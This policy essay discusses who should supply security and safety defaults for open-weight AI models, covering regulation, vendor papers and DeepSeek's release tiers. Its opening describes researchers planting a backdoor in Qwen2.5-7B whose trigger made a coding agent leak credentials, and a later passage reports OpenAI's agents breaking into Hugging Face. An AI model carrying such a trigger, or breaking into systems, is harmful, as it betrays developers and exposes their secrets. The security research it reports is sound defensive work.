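A model-sharing site can protect developers from tampered files without reading any customer's messages. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics card to hide a backdoor in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they ran the copy through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the backdoor's trigger caused the model to leak a project's credentials. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes the experiment and reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature to confirm that a file matches the one its maker published.

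Hugging Face's download tool could check signatures for everyone without causing the false refusals that make developers turn filters off. This would mainly burden people who upload unsigned copies. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft already scans popular models in its Azure catalogue for malware and tampering. These checks protect the developer from unsafe files, but they don't protect a visitor who asks the finished chatbot about self-harm.

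Cloud platforms have a stronger reason to filter what a model writes, because they sign contracts with the people who use it. Microsoft has promised to defend Azure OpenAI customers against copyright claims over a model's output if they keep certain filters and other safeguards in place. A customer who removes them loses that protection, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them and probably has more effect than warning its engineers would.

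*Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, warns that developers who run an open model themselves may not get a provider's promise to cover losses from harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output. If a salon's chatbot gives a customer dangerous advice, the salon company may have to answer for it alone. That gives the company a reason to add a filter, but only if somebody there knows about the risk. It puts little pressure on the model's maker, who was better placed to supply one.

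### What governments ask for

In April 2023 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published guidance that puts the burden of security on software makers. It calls a product "secure by default" if it resists common attacks as soon as a customer installs it, with no extra charge and little or no configuration. The guidance also suggests replacing hardening guides, which explain how to make a product safe, with loosening guides, which explain how to relax a safe product's settings and what each change risks. A loosening guide for Ollama would explain to the salon engineers that setting `OLLAMA_HOST` to 0.0.0.0 removes the only thing keeping strangers out.

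The guidance is voluntary and covers security, not what a model writes. In November 2023 CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published similar advice for AI systems, asking developers to choose default settings that are broadly secure against common threats. Government purchasing might have given such advice more force, but in January 2026 the White House budget office stopped requiring federal software suppliers to attest to secure development practices, though agencies can still ask them to.

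The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to sell products with digital elements in a secure default configuration, unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product. The Act became law in December 2024. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and meet the remaining requirements, including the one on defaults, from 11 December 2027.

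Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially falls outside the Act. Foundations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use, such as the Linux Foundation, count as "stewards", with lighter duties and no fines. A company that gives a program away and earns money from a related service can still count as a manufacturer. This could include the company behind Ollama, which sells a cloud service. If so, an Ollama container that opens a model to the internet with no login would be hard to defend as a secure default.

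The Act's requirements, however, concern unauthorised access, data protection, security updates and similar matters, and none of them requires a model to refuse a harmful request. A version of vLLM could meet them all while serving a model that writes phishing emails for anyone with a valid password.

The EU's AI Act covers models, but few of its rules help careless developers. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can fine them for failures from August 2026. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, including the duty to explain a model's capabilities and limitations to the companies that build on it. The exemption removes one of the few rules that might have helped the salon engineers. It doesn't apply to the most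 powerful models, whose makers must also assess and reduce serious risks.

Developers who modify a model can take on a maker's duties, but only if the modification is very large. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model for three epochs on eighteen thousand tickets, at 500 tokens each, takes roughly 10^18 calculations. Even for the smallest model the guidelines normally cover, the threshold is about 3 × 10^22, some 25,000 times more. The salon company would have to tell its customers that they are talking to a machine, but these rules would not require it to check whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals.

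### What the companies themselves propose

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on managing open models in business. According to Help Net Security, they warn that organisations running open models may have to supply controls that a provider would otherwise handle, including input filtering, output moderation, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. This seems almost the reverse of CISA's guidance. They add that merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections, just as fine-tuning can.

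This is accurate, and a bank could act on it. The salon company has two engineers for those five jobs, and they would first have to come across the paper. The paper also doesn't mention that its publishers could include safeguards by default. NVIDIA could ship its next Nemotron model with NemoGuard already connected, and Microsoft, which already filters by default on Azure, could ship its open Phi models with a filter too. On 1 December, NVIDIA followed the paper with Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training methods that developers can download from GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a founder of one partner company as saying that security must be "built into that process, not bolted on after", but developers who download a model still have to add Model Risk Bench themselves.

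DeepSeek, the Chinese maker of widely used open models, set out its own approach two days later. The filters on its website and paid service don't travel with the downloadable model, so DeepSeek says it will test every model it plans to release openly without them. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how the results determine what happens next:

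| Tier | How capable the model is in a risk area | Condition for an open release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the best closed ones | Extra risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best models of any kind | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin, plus the committee's approval |

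Testing without the filters fairly measures what a careless developer will actually run. But DeepSeek uses the results to decide whether to publish the model, not whether to include a filter with it. A small model like one the salon company would choose probably belongs in L1, and a customer who needs a helpline falls outside all four risk areas. Liu also doubts that companies will always keep such promises when doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

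No common standard covers these decisions, so each company writes its own rules. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel compared OpenAI, which delayed gpt-oss and deliberately trained it to misbehave as a test before release, with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which published models of similar ability within weeks without comparable tests. DeepSeek's policy narrows that gap. A November 2026 proposal, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describes open models as shifting the burden of managing risk to users and communities.

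### Should the choice belong to developers?

One argument for letting developers set the defaults is that no single filter suits both a pharmacy and a crime novelist. Companies that signed the July 2026 letter defending open models, which Microsoft published, stress that customers can adapt a model to their own needs without depending on one provider. A default list of forbidden subjects would apply a few companies' judgement in every country where people use their models. Artificial Analysis left bias, manipulation and ideology out of its index because the correct response to them is a matter of judgement.

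Researchers have a more practical objection to default filtering. If vLLM did this, a scientist measuring how often a model gives harmful answers could measure the filter instead, and might publish the result before noticing. Safeguards can also obstruct defenders. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models.

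These arguments are strong against protections that nobody can switch off, like the ones Hugging Face ran into, but weaker against a default that all of these people can change. Autonomy also matters less when nobody has made a choice. The salon engineers never chose an unfiltered chatbot, and the visitors who use it had no say.

The scientist's problem is the hardest for a default to solve, but a server could avoid much of it by setting the filter according to how the server is used. vLLM could leave the filter off for experiments that run entirely on one machine, then turn it on and notify the user when the server starts accepting requests from other machines. Researchers who share a server would need one extra flag to keep the filter off. The default categories could be limited to harms that almost everyone condemns, which is where Artificial Analysis began, and each company could add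 its own.

Somebody would still have to choose the classifier, update it and answer complaints, and it would be unfair to expect volunteers to do that. The companies behind the July letter could pay for it. But Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that Google and OpenAI supported the letter without joining the Open Secure AI Alliance, the group of more than 30 companies that NVIDIA brought together three days later to build shared safety tools.
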